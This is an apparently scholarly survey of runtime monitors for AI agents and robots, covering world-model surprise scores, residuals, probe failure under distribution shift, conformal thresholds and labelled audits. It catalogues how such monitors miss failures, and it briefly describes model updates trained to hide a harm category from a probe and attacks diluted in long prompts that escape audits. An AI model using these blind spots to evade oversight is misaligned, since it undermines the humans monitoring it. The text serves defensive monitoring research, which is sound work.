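$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

Suppose the prior probability that a door is open is 98%. If the camera shows an open door and the posterior probability rises to 99%, the score is 0.003. If the camera shows a shut door and the posterior probability that it is shut is 95%, the score is about 3.5.

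Randomness raises the score even when the model is right. If people open and shut the door unpredictably, the correct prior is 50% for each state, and an image raises the posterior for the state it shows to about 99%. The score is about 0.64 every time, about 200 times the score for the door that was reliably open.

### A threshold that the model computes itself

To set a threshold by hand, an engineer needs some idea of how large a change to expect. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, which they first posted in 2023, replace the fixed threshold with one that DreamerV2's world model computes at every step. Let $h_0$ be an empty history. They treat an observation as normal if

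$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(h_t)\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(h_0)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(h_t, x_t) \,\|\, q(h_0, x_t)\big)$$

The left side is the surprise score. The first term on the right is the surprise the observation would cause without any history, and the second measures how far an estimate from the image alone differs from the full estimate. In familiar conditions, the model predicts well from the history, so the left side might be 0.5 and the right side 6 − 2 = 4. After a change, the model predicts poorly from the history and the image is harder to interpret. The left side might then rise to 5 and the right side fall to 6 − 3 = 3, which triggers the alarm because the left side now exceeds the right.

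The researchers trained agents in standard environments, then changed the rules or the appearance and ran 300 episodes without retraining. They measured how many steps passed between the first visible sign of the change and the alarm, and how well the surprise score separated normal from changed conditions. The table shows five of their many tests.

| Environment and change | Average delay (steps) | AUROC |
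|---|---|---|
| Freeway: invisible cars | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
| Walker: higher friction | 5.9 | 0.99 or more |
| Seaquest: altered gravity | 45.8 | 0.95 |
| Boxing: one-armed boxer | 52.6 | 0.71 |
| Quadruped: higher damping | 112.9 | 0.51 |

Damping affects how quickly a movement dies away. The agents saw only images, and a slightly slower leg may look almost the same from one step to the next. This could explain why the score was no better than chance. Changes in dynamics aren't always hard to detect, though, as the friction result shows.

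The false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment reported. A rival detector with hand-tuned settings averaged 28% in the robot-control environments and 31% in Atari games. It often detected changes sooner on a pole-balancing task, but its false-alarm rate there reached 68%.

Detection also depends on the world model. On the three changes to Freeway, the surprise score had an AUROC of at least 0.98 with DreamerV2, but only 0.68 to 0.88 with a transformer-based model that had learned some of the game's states poorly.

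### Harmless novelty

In one experiment, the agent had always walked from the left side of a small grid world through a door to a goal on the right. It had no reason to look back, so the world model never learned what the door looks like from the other side. The researchers then disabled the goal and counted a detection as correct only if it concerned the disabled goal. Accuracy was 0.49, because the detector also flagged the unfamiliar view of the door. When they trained an agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91.

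The detector correctly flagged the view as new to the model, but an overseer would have received alarms about a harmless door. As an agent gets better at its task, it tends to visit fewer kinds of situations, so its world model may predict more of the world poorly even when the world hasn't changed.

### Robots with damaged joints and slippery tyres

Residuals have also worked on a physical machine. In Domberg and Schildbach (2025), *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, a small quadcopter flew around a square while a DreamerV3 world model predicted its movement 16 steps ahead. When the experimenters hit the quadcopter with a broomstick, the observation residual peaked clearly, then returned to normal once the quadcopter regained its balance. The residual was noisier than in simulation throughout the flight, because the world model was trained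 in a simulator that did not exactly match the real machine.

A simulated arm from the same study shows how hard it can be to choose one threshold. The smoothed residual peaked at about 1.5 while the arm fetched a ball, then settled at about 0.4 as it held the ball at a target. After the experimenters damaged the arm by tripling the gear ratio of its elbow joint, the residual rose to about 1.0. Any fixed threshold low enough to detect the damage would therefore have flagged normal work too. The residuals for reward and for the elbow's own rotation both rose sharply after the damage.

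In the 2026 study, an alarm starts further training of both the world model and the policy. The experimenters halved the gear ratio of a random joint in a simulated walking figure. In ANYmal, a four-legged robot, they cut the speed of the three actuators in one hind leg to a third. The method detected both changes quickly. Most of the walking figure's measurements moved back towards their old values within about 10,000 steps. ANYmal's gait became stable after about 5,000 steps, though at least one ANYmal run never recovered.

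When they also moved an agent from a simulator to a real model car, the observation residual surged at once. After the agent had adapted, they put socks on the car's rear wheels. The car sometimes spun out in corners and the agent's reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation residual barely changed. The residual for angular velocity, which is how fast the car turns, showed a clear peak. Averaging can hide such a peak. If 20 quantities normally have equal residuals and one rises fivefold, the average rises by only 20%. Monitoring each quantity separately avoids this problem but creates 20 chances of a false alarm at every step instead of one.

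A rolling threshold can miss a slow change even if the program checks each quantity separately. Suppose tyre wear raises a residual by 0.0001 per step, with noise of standard deviation 0.02, and the program compares the residual with its average over the last 200 steps. That average lags by only about 0.01, or half a standard deviation, so the trend never triggers the alarm, even after 5,000 steps, when the residual has risen by 0.5. A fixed baseline would catch the drift, but it would also keep flagging any harmless change that lasted.

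### When the sensor is wrong instead of the model

A large discrepancy between prediction and observation could mean that either one is wrong. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, assume that the observation is at fault. They added noise, glare, delays and other faults to the sensors of DreamerV3 agents in two simulators, one of them for driving. Average surprise rose with the intensity of the noise.

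Their agent then ignores the sensors that cause the surprise. It looks for the subset of sensors $i$ whose combined observation has the lowest score:

$$\arg\min_i \; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t^{(i)}) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

Six sensors have 63 non-empty subsets, so the researchers used a faster search that performed about as well as trying them all. A missing sensor also raises the model's surprise, so they randomly removed sensors during training. The agent still earned high rewards in the driving simulator when up to five sensors failed. Under Gaussian noise, it did about as well as an agent trained on that noise.

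In these tests, at least one sensor always stayed intact and the world behaved normally, so trusting the model made sense. The same rule could be dangerous at the shut door, where the camera contradicts the model's prediction of an open doorway. Dropping the camera lowers the surprise score, and the robot drives on. For agents with a single sensor, the researchers let the world model's prediction replace an observation that looks too corrupted. During those steps, an overseer has no trusted observation to compare with the prediction.

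### Penalising unfamiliar plans before acting

A planner can also check for unfamiliar situations before it acts. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add such a check to DINO-WM and call the result WM-VAE. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the same images as the world model. It reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so the size of its error indicates how far a predicted state lies from the training data. The planner minimises

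$$L = L_g + w \sum_i L_r^{z_i}$$

where $L_g$ is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, $L_r^{z_i}$ is the reconstruction error of the $i$-th predicted state, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. A plan that seems to reach the goal through unfamiliar states therefore becomes less attractive, which should reduce the planner's tendency to select plans that the model overrates.

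The researchers deliberately used small training sets and tested the planner on simulated grains, rope and cloth. The table gives the average distance from the goal over five scenes per task.

| Task | No penalty (DINO-WM) | $w = 0.125$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.375$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grains | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Rope | 1.39 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| Cloth | 9.23 | 7.40 | 5.37 | 8.25 | 6.11 |

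With the best weight for each task, the distance fell by 7%, 27% and 42%. The true gains may be smaller, because the test used only five scenes and the best weights were picked on those same scenes. Rope and cloth improved at every weight, which is more convincing than any single figure.

The penalty wouldn't help at the shut door. The model predicts that the robot will end up inside the office, and the autoencoder reconstructs that state well because the office is familiar from every training run. The autoencoder can detect whether a predicted state is unfamiliar, but not whether the action still leads to it. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the penalty also discourages the planner from using good plans that are new.

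*Pre-VLA* (2026) also checks actions before the robot takes them. It uses a trained network to score each proposed action sequence for safety and expected benefit, which raised average success on LIBERO from 30.8% to 37.6%. Unlike a residual, the score does not require waiting for an observation, but it also cannot be checked against one before the robot moves.

### A separate world model for an opaque agent

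Engineers can check predictions even in agents that don't plan. The agents in the Dreamer experiments, for example, learned their policies inside a world model but chose actions directly at run time, without searching for plans. If an agent has no world model, engineers can attach a separate one.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, do this for a robot policy that commits to 50 actions at a time. At ten actions a second, the robot moves for five seconds before the policy receives another image. If a mug slips from the gripper after 1.5 seconds, the policy keeps issuing commands as though the robot still held it. Meanwhile, a separate frozen world model predicts image features for the next few steps from the latest image and the remaining actions. The monitor converts each discrepancy $d_t$ into

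$$\tilde d_t = \frac{d_t - \mu^{(\ell)}}{\sigma^{(\ell)}}$$

where $\mu^{(\ell)}$ and $\sigma^{(\ell)}$ are the mean and standard deviation in successful episodes for predictions $\ell$ steps ahead. This prevents the monitor from treating the normally larger errors of longer predictions as a warning.

A small network combines recent discrepancies into a risk score. Liu and colleagues trained it on successful episodes, failures and artificial disturbances with marked starting times, so the system needs labels during training but not at run time. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of successful episodes should trigger an alarm. This guarantee assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration episodes, and Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't cover distribution shift.

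The evaluation used simulated kitchen tasks with physical disturbances and measured how often each detector raised an alarm early enough for the robot to recover, with false alarms in about 5% of episodes.

| Detector | Timely detections |
|---|---|
| World model that receives the robot's actions | 77.9% |
| Probe on the policy's features | 68.6% |
| World model without actions | 48.6% |
| World model trained with shuffled actions | 37.9% |

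A moving arm changes the camera image even when all goes well, so a model that isn't given the actions can't easily separate expected changes from unexpected ones. The comparison with the probe is less direct because the probe read the policy's features only when the policy committed to new actions, and so could not respond to a mug that slipped afterwards. Updating such policy-based scores at every observation would have required about 382 extra runs of the large policy network per episode. Part of the world model's advantage in this test is therefore that it can use new images with little compute.

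Liu and colleagues used the alarm to decide when the policy should rewrite its remaining actions. This raised the success rate to 31.5%, from 27.6% with replanning at fixed intervals, using almost the same number of policy calls. Two further additions raised it to 36.1%. Unnecessary alarms did some harm, as Wang and colleagues also warn in their survey of world models. The full system intervened in 4.8% of undisturbed episodes and caused failure in 2.1% of those that would otherwise have succeeded.

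*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also attaches a separate world model to existing robot policies. Its detector is a transformer that takes the world model's predicted features as input and is trained on the final success or failure of each episode. The detector is therefore a probe on the world model's activations, not a comparison of predictions with observations. Its AUROC on three sets of long simulated tasks was 0.89, 0.84 and 0.76, compared with 0.91, 0.83 and 0.72 for the best competing method on each.

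The detector can also fail, as a probe can, when the policy changes. It had an AUROC of 0.94 when trained on real-robot episodes from the policy π0.5 and tested on episodes from another policy, ACT, but 0.56 when trained on ACT and tested on π0.5. The researchers suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from a missed object by picking up the next one and then returning, which a detector trained on ACT could misclassify as failure. A plain residual would not raise this false alarm, because picking up the wrong object can still match the predicted effect of the commands. For the same reason, it might fail to detect that the robot was doing the wrong task.

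### Errors that produce no residual

Sensors can only test predictions about the course of action the agent takes. Suppose the delivery robot has learned from its collision that the door is always shut, and someone then leaves it open for good. The planner chooses the yard every day, its predictions about the yard come true, and the residual stays near zero. The model's prediction for the direct route is wrong, but the robot never tests it. He et al. found that MuZero's reward predictions were worst for the actions it was least likely to take, which also produce the fewest residuals.

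MuZero has a further limitation, because a value-equivalent model predicts no observations. An overseer can compare predicted with actual rewards, but in Go the reward arrives only at the end of the game. It is also possible to check whether successive values agree:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - v_t$$

If the model predicts a value of 10, receives a reward of 1 and then predicts a value of 9, with $\gamma = 1$, then $\delta_t = 0$. But $\delta_t$ would also be 0 if both values were 5 too high. Training MuZero to predict its own future latent states, as Anand and colleagues did, would provide another prediction to check, though an overseer could not readily interpret an error in a latent state.

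Even a model that predicts images may omit important information, such as how firmly a gripper holds a glass, which a camera can't show. Wang and colleagues describe FAWAM, a system that predicts the forces at the end of the arm, so that contact errors invisible in the image produce a residual.

### What an alarm implies for a probe

An overseer who reads a probe on the same agent could use the world model's alarm as a warning that conditions have changed, but whether the probe is still accurate depends on the change. At the shut door, a probe for attempts would still be right after the alarm, while a probe for arrivals would be wrong. If new lighting disturbs the image encoding that the world model and the probe rely on, both may fail.

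Domberg and Schildbach assume that a large prediction error marks a situation the policy can't handle, because the policy and the world model learn from the same data. That assumption doesn't extend easily to a probe, which engineers usually fit on a different and smaller set of episodes. The world model may predict a situation well even if the probe's fitting data didn't include it, so the probe can fail without a large prediction error to signal the failure.

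CheckVLA's results suggest roughly how much an alarm should lower trust in a signal taken from the policy. In ordinary episodes where the policy's uncertainty was low when it committed to its actions, the robot failed 12% of the time if the world model's risk score was also low and 48% if it was high. Episodes with low uncertainty and high risk made up a quarter of the total and almost half of all failures. These results use the policy's uncertainty as the signal, so a probe that predicts its next action might behave differently.

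The end of an alarm is weaker evidence about a probe's accuracy than its start. When Domberg and Schildbach's agent adapts to damage, training changes the weights of both the world model and the policy, and the residuals fall as the predictions improve. A probe fitted before the damage would then be reading activations from a changed network. Because nothing in the adaptation refits the probe, its errors could remain after the residuals return to normal.

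## Detecting probe failure when labels are missing

An overseer can compare a world model's prediction with the next observation, but has no such observation to compare with a probe's score. The probe's formula, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, gives a score between 0 and 1 for any activations, including ones unlike anything in the fitting data, and the score can stay close to 0 or 1 after the probe has stopped working. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulates this failure by gradually distorting the inputs to a frozen safety classifier. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the same as guessing, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier gave 72% of its wrong answers with high confidence.

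### Labels that arrive late or never

Some probes predict events that can be observed later, so their labels are only delayed. If a probe predicts an agent's action five steps ahead, its label arrives five steps later. At 20 steps a second, a program could track accuracy over the last 200 predictions and detect a sudden breakdown within seconds. If a probe predicts task failure, its label may not arrive until the episode ends. In both cases the label arrives too late to help with the prediction it belongs to, but the overseer can use it to judge whether to trust later ones.

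Intervening removes some of these labels. If an overseer stops the delivery robot whenever a probe predicts a collision, nobody learns whether the robot would have collided. The remaining labels all come from runs that the probe scored as safe, so the overseer can count misses but not false alarms.

No later event reliably shows whether a request was malicious or an answer was deceptive. A successful deception, for example, looks like an honest answer to the person who receives it. Someone has to investigate and label each case, which is expensive, so engineers want checks that need only unlabelled data.

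### What unlabelled activations cannot reveal

Two lines are enough to show the limit of such checks. Let $h$ be a single activation that is either 0 or 1, and $y$ the true label:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{Before:}\quad & P(h=1) = 0.4, \quad y = h \\ \text{After:}\quad & P(h=1) = 0.4, \quad y = 1 - h \end{aligned}$$

A probe that answers "yes" when $h = 1$ is always right before the change and always wrong after it. The activations have the same distribution in both cases, so the overseer cannot distinguish the cases from activations alone, however many activations it collects.

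Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. Even an engineer who knows the labelled fitting distribution and the distribution of new inputs perfectly cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy without an assumption about the shift that fixes the new relation between inputs and labels.

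The choice of assumption matters a lot. Suppose an activation is on in 80% of positive cases and never in negative ones, and a probe flags a case when it is on. Half of the fitting cases are positive, so the probe flags 40% of them and is right 90% of the time. In deployment it flags only 8%. Two standard assumptions give different explanations:

- **Covariate shift:** each activation value still goes with the same proportion of positives. Accuracy is then 85%, and the probe catches only 34% of positive cases.
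- **Label shift:** positive cases have become rarer but produce the same activations as before. Accuracy is then 98%, and the probe still catches 80% of them.

The unlabelled data are identical under both. Other assumptions also make an estimate possible. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), for example, assumes that only the labels and a few input features shift.

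Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimate called average thresholded confidence. An engineer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases, then uses the share of new cases above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy on new cases. On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those from earlier methods. In the two-line example, the method would estimate 100% accuracy both before and after the change.

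### Distance from the fitting data

Although unlabelled activations can't reveal a changed relation to the label, they can reveal that the inputs have changed. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the fitting activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. A difference counts for more in directions where the fitting data varied little. If two uncorrelated activations had standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a change of 0.5 would give a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second.

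Distance detectors raise many alarms about harmless novelty. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested three detectors that compare a robot's camera images with those from successful runs. When the robot had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, all three detectors flagged every run, whether it failed or succeeded. A detector of this kind did well on a block-pushing task because unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure in that task.

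A response's distance from known examples also doesn't show whether it is more or less safe. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) scores responses by their similarity to known safe ones. These scores either tracked safety weakly or ranked less safe responses higher, and they did worse than simple features of style.

A linear probe's score depends only on $w \cdot h$, so a small shift in activations along $w$ can move many cases across the threshold, while even a large shift at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the score. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze probes for harmful prompts and replaced the underlying language model with a later version. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, a standard measure of activation similarity stayed above 0.99 at every layer (1 means equivalent), but the probe flagged about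 three times as many harmless prompts.

### Rescoring stored examples

Shire and Kim found a better check for this kind of change. After an update, the engineer rescores the harmless prompts originally used to set the threshold. This needs no new labels because the engineer already knows they are harmless.

One update raised the share of harmless prompts flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%. Another cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC fell by less than 0.006 in both cases, so the probe still ranked prompts almost as well and only the threshold had become wrong. The second update also reduced flags on harmless prompts to about a twentieth of their old rate. An engineer checking 5,000 stored harmless prompts would see about 3 flags instead of 50, and might mistake the drop for an improvement if they were worried only about false alarms.

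Shire and Kim's check estimates how the false-alarm rate has changed from the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores, before ($\mu_0, \sigma_0$) and after ($\mu_1, \sigma_1$) the update:

$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

Here $T$ is the threshold and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a point. If the scores start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the update moves them to mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2, then $G \approx 6.4$.

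The table compares four checks across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. Damage means the false-alarm rate at least doubled or at least halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall in AUROC, or low AUROC | 2% | 0% |
| Any significant change in score distribution | 97% | 46% |
| Estimated change in false-alarm rate ($G$) | 92% | 10% |
| Counting flags on stored prompts | 94% | 11% |

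Average thresholded confidence caught only 48% of damaged cases in the same comparison.

The stored prompts never change, however, so rescoring them can't reveal that users have started to send different ones. Rescoring also covers only harmless prompts, so $G$ would stay near 1 if an update lowered only the scores of harmful prompts.

### Disagreement among probes

An engineer can also fit several probes and track how often they disagree. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so restarting the optimiser from different weights gives practically the same probe. The probes therefore need to differ in their training data, layer or design.

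Two probes may rely on different activations that both matched the label throughout the fitting data. If the activations stop matching each other under new conditions, the probes disagree, and the overseer knows without any labels that one probe is wrong. But the probes agree and are both wrong if the activations still match each other and no longer match the label.

Probes that rely on the same shortcuts are likely to agree on wrong answers. On one Gemma model, every probe design that Wang, Wei and colleagues tried misclassified at least 70% of the harmless rewrites of malicious prompts, so any two designs must have both been wrong on at least 40% of the rewrites.

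### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a way of setting a threshold with a guaranteed limit on errors. To limit false alarms on a robot, an engineer records the highest monitor score in each of $n$ successful episodes, sorts these scores and, for a target rate $\delta$, uses the $k$-th smallest as the threshold:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

With 50 episodes and $\delta = 10\%$, the threshold is the 46th-lowest score. The guarantee requires the old and new episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of a new successful episode is then equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or about 9.8%.

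The argument works for any monitor, even a useless one, but it fails when conditions change. If successful episodes tend to score higher in a new building than in the old one, the ranks are no longer equally likely. The percentile threshold that Mahato and Ren used had no guarantee even in familiar conditions, and it raised over three warnings per unaltered episode.

Small calibration sets limit the guarantee too. With ten episodes, setting the threshold at the highest score still allows a false-alarm rate of 1/11, or about 9%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses a stricter standard that requires 95% confidence that the chosen threshold's own false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Meeting it takes at least 59 independent negative cases, since $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05. These guarantees don't limit misses, because a monitor that never raises an alarm meets every false-alarm target.

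Several experiments show what happens when exchangeability fails:

- *ConformalGuard* (2026) sets thresholds for 1% false alarms on legitimate emails from one source, then tests them on another. One classifier's rate rose to 2.1%, while another's stayed below 1%.
- *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses sets of answers that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. When other language models unanimously supported a wrong answer, the figure fell to 74%, although the questions were the same.
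- *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests conformal thresholds on robots. One common type met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new tasks.

The robot figures for familiar tasks are less worrying than they look, because the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and any single set can miss the target. The drop on new tasks is too large to explain this way.

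Even without labeled data, an overseer can sometimes tell that a guarantee has failed. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), a classifier returns every label whose confidence clears a conformal threshold. On data from a different network environment, it returned no labels for 96% to 100% of inputs, which would be rare under familiar conditions. An overseer could notice this immediately, but a shift that left confidence high would produce no such sign.

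### A second kind of monitor

A monitor that uses different information from the probe may fail in different cases. Residual alarms and the Gemini cascade both pair a probe with such a monitor, though Kramár and colleagues conclude that distribution shift also remains difficult for language-model classifiers. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) recommends combining probes for false statements with the model's confidence in its output, because the two signals only partly overlap.

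*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents FIPER, a robot monitor that raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unusual and its actions are uncertain. To detect unusual observations, FIPER uses a small network trained to imitate a fixed random network on images from successful runs. The small network imitates less accurately on unfamiliar images, so its error measures novelty.

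For actions, FIPER draws many possible action sequences from the policy for the same image, divides the robot's workspace into cells, and computes the entropy of the positions at each planned step:

$$-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in cell $c$. If half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the entropy is only 1 bit, although the samples lie far apart. Sixteen samples in sixteen different cells give 4 bits. FIPER therefore treats a choice between two clear options as much less uncertain than a scattered set of actions. It adds up both scores over recent steps, so that a single odd image doesn't trigger an alarm.

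Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, mostly with altered objects or starting positions.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Separate for each time step | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals | Conformal, varying over time | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal | Separate for each time step | 100% | 95% |
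| Either signal | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |

The version that caught 91% of failures raised its alarms, on average, 30% of the way to the time limit. But its threshold has no conformal guarantee, and it flagged about a third of successful runs. The researchers also chose the threshold type and the number of steps to add up based on results from these five tasks, so performance on a new task may be worse. Even the conformal versions exceeded their false-alarm targets of 1% to 10%, as expected when most test runs come from altered conditions.

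Agia's monitor, Sentinel, instead raises an alarm if either of two detectors does. The first, STAC, works with robot policies that plan several actions, execute only the first few and then plan again, as many do. It measures how much successive plans differ where they overlap and adds up these differences over the episode. The total gets high if the robot keeps switching between left and right. STAC can miss a robot that pushes steadily against a shut door, because its plans stay consistent, so the second detector uses a vision-language model to check whether a video of the run shows progress.

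STAC alone detected 44% of steady failures. Combining it with the vision-language model raised that to 93%, with 7% more false alarms. The vision-language model took about 14 seconds to respond, which is too slow to prevent a sudden collision. In 20 runs with a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of the ten successes.

Römer and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on failures and on successes) of 71% for STAC on Agia's recordings of the block-pushing task, whereas Agia reports over 90%. The settings differed, so both figures may be correct. Römer and colleagues also found that adding up scores over a whole episode, as STAC does, identifies failures mainly because failed runs last longer. Such a score may partly measure elapsed time, and so may the OpenVLA probe.

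Both monitors check whether a robot is failing at its task. Neither would flag an agent that competently pursued a harmful goal in familiar surroundings and with consistent plans.

### Labelled audits

The remaining option is to pay people to label some cases. For rare events, random sampling is very expensive. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is positive and the probe's recall has fallen to 50%. A random case is then a missed positive with probability 1 in 20,000, and the number of cases $n$ that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss satisfies

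$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^n = 0.95$$

so $n \approx 60{,}000$. At one minute per case, that is 1,000 hours of work. The sample would contain about six positives, half of them missed.

A single miss would also be weak evidence that recall had fallen, because the same audit would find at least one miss 45% of the time even if recall were still 90%. Estimating a recall near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 positive cases, and finding that many by random sampling takes about a million cases.

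Sampling by score can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a probe misses 50 of the 100 positives in a million cases, and 40 of those misses are among the 10,000 cases that scored just below the threshold. One in 250 of these cases is then a miss, so labeling about 750 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A random audit would need about 80 times as many labels.

This works only if the probe still ranks positives above most negatives, which is part of what the audit is supposed to test. If the missed positives now score like ordinary harmless cases, the auditor has less than a 4% chance of finding one with the same 750 labels, and would probably conclude that the probe was fine. Attacks diluted in very long prompts would produce this result.

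An auditor can guard against this by also sampling low-scoring cases and weighting each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection. If another 750 labels are spread over the other 990,000 cases, each miss found among them counts as 1,320 misses, while each one found near the threshold counts as about 13. The estimate is right on average, but in this example the 990,000 cases would add nothing to it in more than 99% of audits and at least 1,320 misses in the rest.

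Planting known positives takes far less effort. If recall has fallen to 50%, five planted positives give a 97% chance of seeing at least one miss, because the probe catches all five with probability $0.5^5$. Shire and Kim tested this kind of check with 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts in each of three categories. It detected every update that had been deliberately trained to hide one category from the probe and had done so without triggering the checks on AUROC or false alarms. Planted prompts can represent only the kinds of harm that engineers already know about, so a probe could catch all of them and still miss a new kind of attack.
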